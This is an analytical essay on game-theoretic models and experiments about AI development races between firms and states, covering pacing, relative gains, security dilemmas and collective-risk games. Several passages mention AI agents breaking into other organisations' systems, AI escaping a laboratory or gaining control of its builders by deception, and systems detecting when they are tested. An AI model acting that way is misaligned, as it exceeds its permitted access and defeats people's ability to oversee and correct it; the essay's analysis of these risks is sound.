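The state that is behind is often the one most likely to take risks. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits until it has caught up before deploying a risky technology. A capable laggard facing a bitter rival deploys at once, because it has little hope of winning any other way. Once it has caught up, it becomes more careful because it can get the same performance more safely. Helping a rival catch up would therefore sometimes make everyone safer, though a government would probably struggle to defend this to voters. *The IAEA Solution* models a milder bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries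 in return.

### Knowing how far ahead the rival is

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the Armstrong model, but the players are states, and luck can let the state with the lower score win. A lead matters more when the race's "decisiveness", m, is higher. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55% of the time if m is 1, and about 88% if m is 10.

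In a more decisive race, states gain more by cutting corners on safety, and the risk is usually higher. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities reduces the risk. When capabilities are secret, the danger comes mainly from weak states that gamble. When capabilities are public, a weak state can learn that it is hopelessly behind, and then it competes less. But two states can also learn that they are nearly level, and in a decisive race they respond by cutting safety drastically. In the main numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

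Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's long-range missiles without offering proof. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built as fast as it could. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, while the United States had 40. Proof of how few missiles the Soviet Union had might have calmed the race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, publicly proved a narrow Soviet lead, and President Eisenhower responded by speeding up the American satellite programme. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they can't confirm it, because the modellers chose one case to fit each situation. The missile race also largely involved building more of a known weapon, and the modellers distinguish that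 kind of race from the kind they study.

One extension of the model fits loss of control better than the basic version, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. With AI, a laboratory in second place could also lose control of its system. If both states' precautions count equally, each benefits less from its own caution and so is less cautious. With μ = 1, full enmity, no luck and no information, the risk rises from 50% to 75%.

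They also find that a democracy takes more risk against an autocracy than against another democracy. This result follows from their assumption that autocracies mind disasters less, so it is not evidence about China.

### Racing or keeping pace with safety

None of these models allows one side to slow down today on the understanding that its rival will slow down tomorrow. Fudenberg and Koh study that possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). They wrote it in September 2026, soon after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development until safety research and institutions catch up.

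Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The capability frontier is the more advanced firm's level. The safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. As the gap widens, this rate stays the same or rises. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

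A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β when both advance together. Both firms discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose both firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If they keep pace with safety, they advance at speed g and run no risk. A stream of profits that starts at 1 is then worth

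1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they race, profits grow faster but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of the whole race in one number, the effective hazard h, which is the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth the same. A constant hazard works like a higher discount rate, so racing is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + h).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which requires

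h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, this comes to 0.02 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, profits grow by 4% a year with racing and 2% with pacing. A 2% annual chance of losing everything exactly cancels the difference. That adds up to about an 18% chance over ten years, so two firms could foresee that risk of ruin and still do no better by slowing down together.

The second, higher cutoff is (1 − g)α. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, this cutoff is 0.10(1 − g), and α − β is again 0.04. The two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions.

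| Effective hazard per year | Racing | Lasting joint pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Equilibrium | Impossible |
| 2% to 5% | Equilibrium | Possible |
| Above 5% | Not an equilibrium | Possible |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down when its rival keeps going. If both slow down, each loses some of its own growth but also suffers less from the other's, so its net loss is only α − β. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth at the full rate α, while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Between 2% and 5%, both firms would rather slow down together, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that always races. This closely resembles the trust dilemma. In one of the paper's examples, which uses different numbers, a leader gets 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up and 0.3448 if it keeps racing, a tiny difference but enough to keep the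 race going.

Above 5%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. This works only for the leader, because the more advanced firm sets the frontier and a firm in second place doesn't make anyone safer by stopping.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to let its lead disappear. It waits or moves only as fast as safety does while the firm behind races to catch up, and from then on they advance together. Joint pacing is easier to start early, because once the frontier is far above the safety threshold, waiting takes too long and remains dangerous throughout, and the leader prefers to race forever.

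Faster safety research favours pacing because it reduces the gains from racing. But lowering the hazard itself encourages racing, much as Stafford and colleagues found. In the example, cutting the hazard from 2.1% to 1.9% a year would rule out permanent joint pacing. Two firms that had run no risk would then race, with about a 17% chance of disaster over ten years.

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms base their choices on everything that has happened so far. In the middle region, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if either stops keeping pace with safety. But if the growth in a firm's own profits outweighs discounting and danger combined, both firms can do better than pacing by cooperating to take turns at risky development.

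The cutoffs depend heavily on how lucrative the race is. If every rate in the example were ten times higher, so that racing made profits grow at 40% a year, pacing together would be worthwhile only once the annual hazard reached 20%.

### What hidden progress does

AI companies often use their most capable models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag before a rival can see new progress. A firm can race secretly during the lag and keep the lead it gains, even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. Below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible whatever the lag, and above the upper cutoff, it can last however long the lag is. Between the two, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough.

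The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on how much better pacing is than racing. With the 5% discount rate and constant 3% annual hazard used above, pacing survives a lag of nearly 12 years. If the hazard is 2.1%, it survives a lag of only about 13 months, and if every rate were then ten times higher, that limit would fall to about six weeks. Hidden progress therefore does the most harm when the firms only slightly prefer pacing.

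This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous, but the two results concern different uses of information. In a race that each side enters with a single choice, a state that knows its rival's capability can use that knowledge only to judge whether cutting corners is worthwhile. If the race goes on for years, the state can also use it to check whether the rival is keeping its side of a bargain. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept this, and suggest that information would play a different role where agreements are possible. The older result is therefore not an argument against inspections, though it does suggest that openness without any agreement could make a close race more dangerous.

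The lag model is too optimistic in assuming that a hidden system creates no danger until its owner deploys it. An uncontrolled system might do damage inside the laboratory or escape from it, and then the most dangerous period would be before deployment, when the rival can't observe the system.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 fits the racing behavior in these models. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that it had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm can lower the danger by stopping, which gives a reason for such a condition.

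In the summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that in late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

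These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop without a guarantee that its rivals will too, which counts against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. But the summer pauses were short and partial, and no company is known to have deliberately let a rival catch up. OpenAI's broader pause in September didn't stop the others. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September. The companies also had reasons to stop that the models of racing leave out. Even a company that never worries about extinction has to consider lawsuits, customers and regulators if its software breaks into somebody else's computers.

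Shared monitoring would be better evidence of pacing than a brief pause. In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had promised to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using such evaluators to shorten the lag.

### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profits, and say only in a footnote that the results "might also apply to US-China AI competition". There are good reasons to be careful about applying them to states. The worst a firm can suffer in the model is the end of its profits, whereas a government might also count the deaths of its citizens, which would make pacing easier to sustain. But governments also compete for power, and much of the value of power is that the other side has less of it. In the model, that means a β close to α. Racing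 together would then gain the two states almost nothing, so even a small hazard would make joint pacing worthwhile. But a state would still lose just as much by slowing down alone, and the range of hazards in which both joint racing and joint pacing are possible would widen.

States may also find it harder than companies do to watch each other. OpenAI and Anthropic work under the same courts and can admit the same evaluators, but the United States and China have no court above them. A secret military project could also stay hidden much longer than a commercial model, which a company builds to sell. A pause by one company doesn't restrain its country if other companies carry on, but a government can order all its companies to slow down together.

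The companies' conduct is therefore only indirect evidence about states. It shows how American firms responded to their own accidents and to one another, but it shows little about how either government would respond if the other country's laboratories slowed down. The models also assume that both sides want to race if they can do so safely enough. Rendall and colleagues doubt this is true of China, which they say does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

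## Relative gains and losses that everyone shares

How hard two states compete depends partly on how much each minds the other's success. Political scientists debated this in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly in relation to trade and weapons. Realists expected states to be wary of cooperating because no authority stands above them to protect them, a condition realists call anarchy. Institutionalists accepted anarchy but thought that treaties, monitoring and repeated dealings could still make cooperation worthwhile.

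Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of the period, wrote that an insecure state considering a profitable deal must ask "Who will gain more?" If the gains split two to one, the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that the institutionalists missed this because they assumed states look only at their own returns. One of his examples is Western Europe's attempt at monetary union between 1972 and 1976. It apparently broke down because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining too much, even though these countries were all at peace with one another.

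### A price on the rival's gain

Grieco expressed the value of an agreement to a state as

U = V − k(W − V).

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds a gap between the two gains. He expected k to be higher between old enemies than between allies, and higher on security than on trade, but always above zero.

Suppose an agreement would bring state A a gain of 3 and state B a gain of 5, and k, the weight A gives to the gap between their gains, is 2. A values the agreement at 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1 and refuses it, even though it would leave A better off.

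B could rescue this agreement by handing A just 0.2 from its own gain. A would then get 3.2 and B 4.8, and A would be indifferent. Governments do make such payments. Sweden, for instance, helped attract Norway to a regional pact in the late 1960s by offering most of the money for a Nordic development bank. An AI agreement would be harder to balance this way because the obvious things to hand over, such as advanced chips or access to models, could strengthen the rival.

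The formula also implies that a state enjoys being ahead for its own sake. If B's k is also 2, B values the original agreement at 5 − 2 × (3 − 5) = 9, though it gains only 5. Grieco said realists did not mean this. In his view, some states may want an advantage over others, but all states fear that others will gain one, so he called them "defensive positionalists". To match his description, the formula should count the gap only when the other side gains more, a restriction that matters a good deal for AI.

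### Adding a disaster that hits both

Now suppose that the same agreement would also remove a chance p of a disaster in which each state would lose 100. Because both would lose the same amount, W − V is zero, and refusing is worth −100p to A whatever the value of k. Accepting is still worth −1, so A accepts if p is above 1%.

So relative gains don't affect how a government values a total loss, but they still affect how it values the agreement. If A's k were 10, it would value the agreement's unequal benefits at −17 and would sign only if the danger were above 17%. A government that detests its rival can fear extinction as much as a friendlier one does and still refuse to sign until the danger is much greater.

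A 2024 blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, makes a more sweeping claim, that "all gains are relative because all goods are divisible". Its example is two states dividing a dollar, where a better deal for one must be a worse deal for the other. This is a fair description of territory or market access, but two states can't divide the absence of extinction. They can divide the burden of achieving it, and they may still be rivals over who bears more.

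### Who pays, who leads and who recovers

Suppose the leading state would lose 4 from a pause, because it has more to give up, and the state behind it would lose 1. If the leader's k is 2, it values the pause at −4 − 2 × (−1 + 4) = −10 and accepts only if the pause removes a danger above 10%. The state behind would accept if the danger were just over 1%, or less if it values catching up. If they shared the loss equally, at 2.5 each, both would accept above 2.5%. At a danger of 5%, then, both states could believe the same estimate and want a pause in principle, yet fail to agree because of how the loss is divided.

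A pause causes a separate quarrel because one side starts ahead. The leader may worry that its rival will use the pause to catch up, and the rival may worry that the pause will keep it behind permanently. The American Enterprise Institute has made the first complaint, and the *Global Times* commentary has made the second. They can't both be right about the same pause, but each government can sincerely hold its own view because nobody knows how much progress would continue in secret or how quickly either side could restart.

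The disaster itself could also harm the rivals unequally. If A lost 60 and B lost 100, the formula as written would make the disaster worth −60 + 2 × 40 = 20 to A, because B would lose 40 more. A purely defensive state would see no benefit in B's larger loss and would still want to avoid losing 60. But it would be less eager than B for an agreement, and it could use B's greater fear to get better terms. The argument for a common interest is therefore strongest when people cannot predict which state would lose more.

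Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) adds a reason why disputes over terms can last. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time can enforce an agreement more easily, because a state that cheats has more to lose. But they also have to live with the terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones. Fearon thinks this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation did.

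When states share a danger, one that holds out for better terms runs the risk while it waits. Suppose the disaster, which would mean a loss of 100, has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, so that each year of delay adds an expected loss of about 0.5 for a state. If A were sure that B would eventually accept 3 while A took 5, A would gain 2 by holding out, and waiting up to four years would be worthwhile. If A also minded being behind, with k at 2, the better terms would be worth 6 more to it than the worse ones, and it would hold out for up to twelve years, over which the chance of disaster is about 6%.

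### How many rivals, and what a lead can do

Two replies to the realists tried to establish when concern about relative gains prevents cooperation. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) found that relative gains matter most when only two states are involved. With more states, A may fall behind B but pull ahead of another. In the original agreement, A gains 3 and B gains 5. If C stays out and gains nothing, and A divides its concern equally between B and C, with a weight of 1 on each, A values the agreement at 3 − 1 × (5 − 3) − 1 × (0 − 3) = 4. Even if A ignores its lead over C, the value is 1, so A still accepts.

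Mosher (2003) disputed this result in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* because he thought it rested on two inaccurate assumptions, one of them about how states measure a gap. The disagreement may not matter for frontier AI, because the United States and China are so far ahead of other countries that a gain on a third country would hardly make up for either one falling behind the other.

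Snidal's more useful finding here is that concern for relative gains does much less harm if the two states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. The earlier worked example, in which joint restraint is worth 0, allows a rough check. The last column below gives the k above which a state that values a lead for its own sake would rather race alone than keep to joint restraint.

| Risk from one racer | Racing alone | Holding back alone | k that makes racing alone attractive |
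|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | −1.45 | Any |
| 10% | −0.1 | −1.9 | Above 0.06 |
| 20% | −1.2 | −2.8 | Above 0.75 |
| 50% | −4.5 | −5.5 | Above 4.5 |

At 10%, the slightest taste for being ahead turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. At 50% it takes an obsession. A larger danger makes racing more costly, and it also narrows the expected gap between winner and loser, because a disaster would leave both with nothing to compare. (The value of winning probably includes some pride in beating the rival already, so adding k counts part of it twice.)

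A defensive state, by contrast, gains nothing extra from a lead, so it stays in the trust dilemma at 10%. But it has more to lose from holding back alone. If the danger is 15% when both race, a defensive state with k at 2 must be about 96% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, compared with 80% for a state that ignores relative gains. So even on Grieco's account of what states want, both could prefer restraint, and the obstacle would be a lack of trust.

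Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected to treating k as a fixed preference. In his model, a state's concern about relative gains comes from the constraints it faces. If a rival can turn a larger share now into a successful attack later, even a state that cares only about its own welfare has to worry about the gap. If the losses from war would outweigh the gains, the gap matters much less, and cooperation becomes possible.

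By this reasoning, a nuclear power should not worry much about a rival's modest lead in AI, because the rival could not use it to conquer them. A decisive advantage would be more worrying. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon doubts even superintelligence could overcome a nuclear state's countermeasures, and others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, the strongest reason to worry about a rival's progress largely disappears. Part of the case for a shared interest in restraint disappears too, because a system that cannot defeat a nuclear state's forces is also less likely to overpower its builders by force, though it might still gain control over them by persuasion or deception.

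The debate was never fully settled. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist case, and called Powell's model constructive but incomplete. The cases in the debate concerned tariffs, currencies and weapons, so they are not direct evidence about extinction. Grieco had chosen to study trade among allies because realism should do badly there, and he wrote that institutionalists who wanted an equally hard test should look at military dealings between East and West. A working limit on the most advanced American and Chinese AI would be a hard test of the same kind.

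### Security that makes others insecure

Two states with no wish to dominate each other can still end up in a race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could blockade Germany and seize its colonies. Germany responded by building a fleet, which frightened Britain in turn. Britain's fear was partly justified, because Germany did intend its fleet for use against Britain.

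Jervis points out that states in a trust dilemma also face difficulties that the simple game leaves out. A rival that is content now may later become dissatisfied, and no leader can bind a successor. A government might trust Xi Jinping or Donald Trump to keep an agreement but be unsure whether their successors would.

Jervis puts most weight on the harm a state would suffer if its rival cheated. A state that can survive its rival's cheating can wait and see, and its calm makes it less threatening to others. During the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides disagreed more about what would happen if the Soviet Union cheated than about whether it would.

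On this account, conditions for cooperation are best when being cheated does a state little harm but a breakdown of cooperation badly harms both sides. Very powerful AI meets only the second condition. The danger of losing control makes a joint race worse, which favours restraint, but the prospect of a decisive advantage makes it more dangerous to hold back alone. Both effects matter to a state that puts its security above everything else, and Jervis expects such a state to react to even small threats.

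It is also hard to tell how threatening the rival's AI is. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities as one counts planes or missiles, so the two sides may judge the balance of power differently. Each side's statements about its own aims therefore matter more. In 2024, Dario Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman, who quote him, think such statements give Beijing and Moscow good reason to fear an American project, whatever its builders intend.

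Brundage and Werner worry that if the Chinese leadership came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it might cut corners on safety, bring forward an invasion of Taiwan or even go to war. They recommend that Washington reassure Beijing and spend money on security work that threatens nobody, such as repairing flaws in widely shared software. This would help, but reassurance is weak if the companies building American AI sell their best models to the Pentagon. Relative and shared gains are hard to separate even in commerce. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry but also said that Americans would benefit from its efficiency.

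The case for racing to build AI can also go wrong by comparing only an American victory with a Chinese one, which leaves out the possibility that neither country races. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 with the same omission, about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and it concluded that Britain should build.

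### Does a threat to humanity refute realism?

The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that threats to humanity are also threats to national survival, and that they pose a problem for realism. His argument uses a realist premise. Grieco quotes Waltz's view that under anarchy "security is the highest end", because states can safely pursue other goals only once their survival is assured. A government that puts survival first should treat human extinction as a national security threat. But the usual realist remedies, arming and keeping up with rivals, cannot protect it from this threat and may increase the danger.

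This is a good objection to anyone who regards extinction as a humanitarian concern that hard-headed states can ignore. But a realist can reply that restraint might remove a small danger to everybody while exposing one's own state to a more likely one. Suppose that racing brings a 4% chance of losing control and a 1% chance of conquest by the rival, while restraint removes the first danger but raises the second to 10%. The state then has a 95% chance of surviving if it races and a 90% chance if it holds back, so a government that cares only about its state's survival will race.

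Its citizens might well prefer the other choice, since most people would live through a conquest. Someone who cares about people or future generations will consider extinction much worse than conquest and accept a higher risk of defeat to avoid it. Sears's argument works in the realists' own terms only if restraint raises the chance of conquest by less than it lowers the chance of losing control, which is four percentage points in this example. Good inspections could bring the added danger below that figure, but proving that extinction would be terrible could not.

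### Defeat, war or loss of control

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, list three dangers of an AI race. The first is that the United States might be overtaken, since at most one side can win. The second is war. They consider a preventive attack uncertain and hard to imagine, because both countries have nuclear weapons and officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a visible runaway improvement in one side's AI could have a similar effect. The third danger, loss of control, "could be far worse" than the other two.

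This is a ranking by severity. They don't estimate how likely each danger is, which a government would need to know before deciding which dangers to accept in order to avoid others. They do cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But an AI system could seek power and fail to get it, so this isn't an estimate of how likely people are to lose control.

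They also conclude that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of superintelligence. Each therefore has a selfish reason to share methods that keep AI under control, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing makes the giver safer even if the rival gains more from it. The exception would be a method that also made the rival's AI more capable.

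People who want American primacy rank the dangers differently. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues grant that this fear was reasonable, given how such a system could aid coercion and manipulation. A country could not recover from a permanent defeat, so such a defeat would be closer to extinction than an ordinary setback is. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that defeat was worse than death.

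Primacy also has a theoretical appeal. If one state became strong enough to impose rules on all the others, anarchy would end, and states would worry much less about who gains more. But getting there is difficult. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. They add that if the builders lost control of the AI along the way, the AI itself might end up at the top of the new hierarchy.

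## What experiments and war games show about common threats

People who share a danger often fail to prevent it, even when preventing it would benefit them all. Since 2008 researchers have studied this failure with a game in which players may lose their money unless the group pays in enough. The game was designed with climate change in mind, but its players resemble rival governments because nobody can force them to contribute, and everyone may suffer if some hold back.

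### Paying to avoid a disaster

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes the original game. Six players started with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. The group needed €120 by the end, an average of €2 per player per round. If it reached the target, the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the researchers spent the collected money on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it fell short, the players lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

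| Chance of loss | Left if all pay an equal share | Average left if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups that faced a 10% risk were sensible to gamble, since gambling left them with more on average than paying would have. At a 50% risk, the average result was the same either way. Only the 90% version tests whether people will prevent a disaster that is clearly worth preventing. Half the groups in that version failed to prevent it, although most of those came close.

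The 90% version of the game was much like the trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, worked out its equilibria. If the group pays exactly €120 and no member pays more than €36, nobody gains by paying less. But if nobody is paying, nobody gains by starting alone. So the groups that failed missed an outcome that would have been stable and good for all of them.

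Success rates depend a good deal on design details. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) ran a 50% version in which a computer made everyone's first three payments of €2. Five of ten groups reached the target, against one of ten in the original. One likely reason is that the early payments were already gone. From then on, giving up was worth €17 on average and finishing was worth €20.

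### Not knowing where the danger begins

In an experiment that the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published in 2012, players had to pay in money to prevent a loss. They cooperated just as well when they did not know how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much they had to pay in to prevent it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much of this second kind of ignorance a group can have and still cooperate. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and every chip paid in earned each member of the group €0.05. If the total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips on average, so a group's 100 cheap chips were unlikely to be enough.

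An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the small return. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has 149, one more chip saves its buyer €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one in twenty, which is worth €0.75. Each player then does better by keeping the euro, so the group faces a prisoner's dilemma again. By this reasoning, cooperation should fail once the range is wider than about 16 chips.

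| Threshold | Value of one more chip | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who paid at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None, though one group cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

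The students knew that, in the widest version, each would go home with €30 if everyone paid in the maximum and €16 if nobody paid anything. They could also communicate before paying, by each proposing a target and making a pledge. As the range widened, the pledges became less reliable.

Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* considers the opposite case, where the threshold is clear and crossing it would be catastrophic. In that case, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Nobody needs inspectors or sanctions if a single act of cheating would visibly bring on the disaster.

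### The unknown threshold in AI

Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system, and this uncertainty could affect whether a state races. In the earlier worked example, a state would race alone only if the risk was below one in eleven. Suppose the danger is equally likely to begin with any of the next 20 generations of AI. The next generation then carries a 5% risk, and the state would build it. If new evidence narrowed the range to the next ten generations, the risk would be 10% and the state would hold back, provided its rival did too.

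Small risks of this kind add up. A government that looked only one generation ahead, and saw the same prize each time, would build nine of the 20 generations before the risk from the next one reached one in eleven. By then, the chance that it had already lost control would be 45%, a risk it would never have accepted in one step.

The laboratory result may not carry straight over to AI, however, because players who stand to lose more can tolerate a wider range of possible thresholds. If the students had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, cooperation could in theory have survived even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. In the worked example, if a state stood to lose 100 instead of 10 in a disaster, a risk of about 1% would be enough to stop it from racing alone, and a range of 50 generations would not tempt it to do so. A government could therefore hold back despite enormous uncertainty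 if it really expected extinction, but it might not if it expected only a damaging accident.

Other differences make restraint harder. The students knew the range and knew that every value in it was equally likely, whereas AI researchers agree on neither. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and groups did especially badly when they didn't know the odds. The journal version, *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), cites earlier experiments in which people who were less sure of the size of a shared resource tended to overestimate it and take too much. Two governments might similarly overestimate how far they can safely go. Generous students could also make up for a stingy one by buying more chips, but if Washington or Beijing built an uncontrollable system, the other could not make up for it by being more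 careful.

There may also be no threshold. If people lose control gradually, as IST expects, each step does a little more harm and the rivals have no clear point at which to stop. In another experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg compared "gradual" climate change, which has no threshold, with "dangerous" climate change, which has an uncertain one. Players contributed more when there was an uncertain threshold, but still not enough to be safe. Talking about a point of no return may therefore do some good even if nobody can locate it.

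Better warning is the obvious remedy. Wong's proposed list of warning signs would be most useful if both governments could learn from it roughly where the danger began, since merely confirming that danger lay somewhere ahead would change little. Barrett and Dannenberg are cautious about early warnings for the climate, which can be false alarms or come too late to act on. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists could never reduce the uncertainty to near zero. Reducing it is probably no easier for AI, because capable systems can often detect when someone is testing them.

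### Unequal players and early promises

The United States and China would start a pause from different positions, and inequality makes the collective-risk game harder. In some of Tavoni and colleagues' groups, the computer took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three during the first three rounds. This left the "rich" players with €40 and the "poor" ones with €28. Some groups could also make non-binding announcements, twice during the game, of how much they meant to pay.

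| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

The experiment had few groups, and by the paper's own test, even the improvement from two to six would occur by chance about one time in twelve, so calling the effect dramatic overstates it. But *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reached a similar conclusion with groups of three, seven and eleven people and a very limited form of communication.

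Early contributions by rich players mattered most. In the first free round, when players could choose how much to pay, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in the groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in those that failed. By the end of the game, successful groups had roughly evened out what each player had paid. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players agreed that the rich should pay more during the free rounds, but only 62% of the rich did. Later experiments suggest that the rich often pay less than their fair share. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that poorer players contributed a disproportionate amount, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, in which players started with between €20 and €60, also found that they shared the effort unfairly.

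The closest parallel in AI to a rich player's early payment would be a first step by the leading country, though that country would give up some of the lead that protects it, while a rich student gives up only money. A state could also exploit its rival's fear. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. The strategies that did best were extortionate ones, in which a player contributes too little and pushes the others to make up the difference.

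Experiments in which students play for a few euros are a poor guide to how often governments would cooperate. A government that feared for its country's survival might try much harder to reach the target, in which case the results are too pessimistic. But the games also leave out most of what makes relative gains frightening. A student who contributes more than another player loses only money, whereas a government that contributes more than a rival might also fear being conquered or voted out of office. The games are more useful for finding out what makes cooperation easier, such as a threshold that everyone knows and an early sign that others will contribute.

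### People in a laboratory AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied race pressure directly by pairing participants and having them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced her 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the risk rose with her share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

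Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. People played unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. In a later analysis, the most reliable influence on a player was the rival's last move. All else equal, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had just made one.

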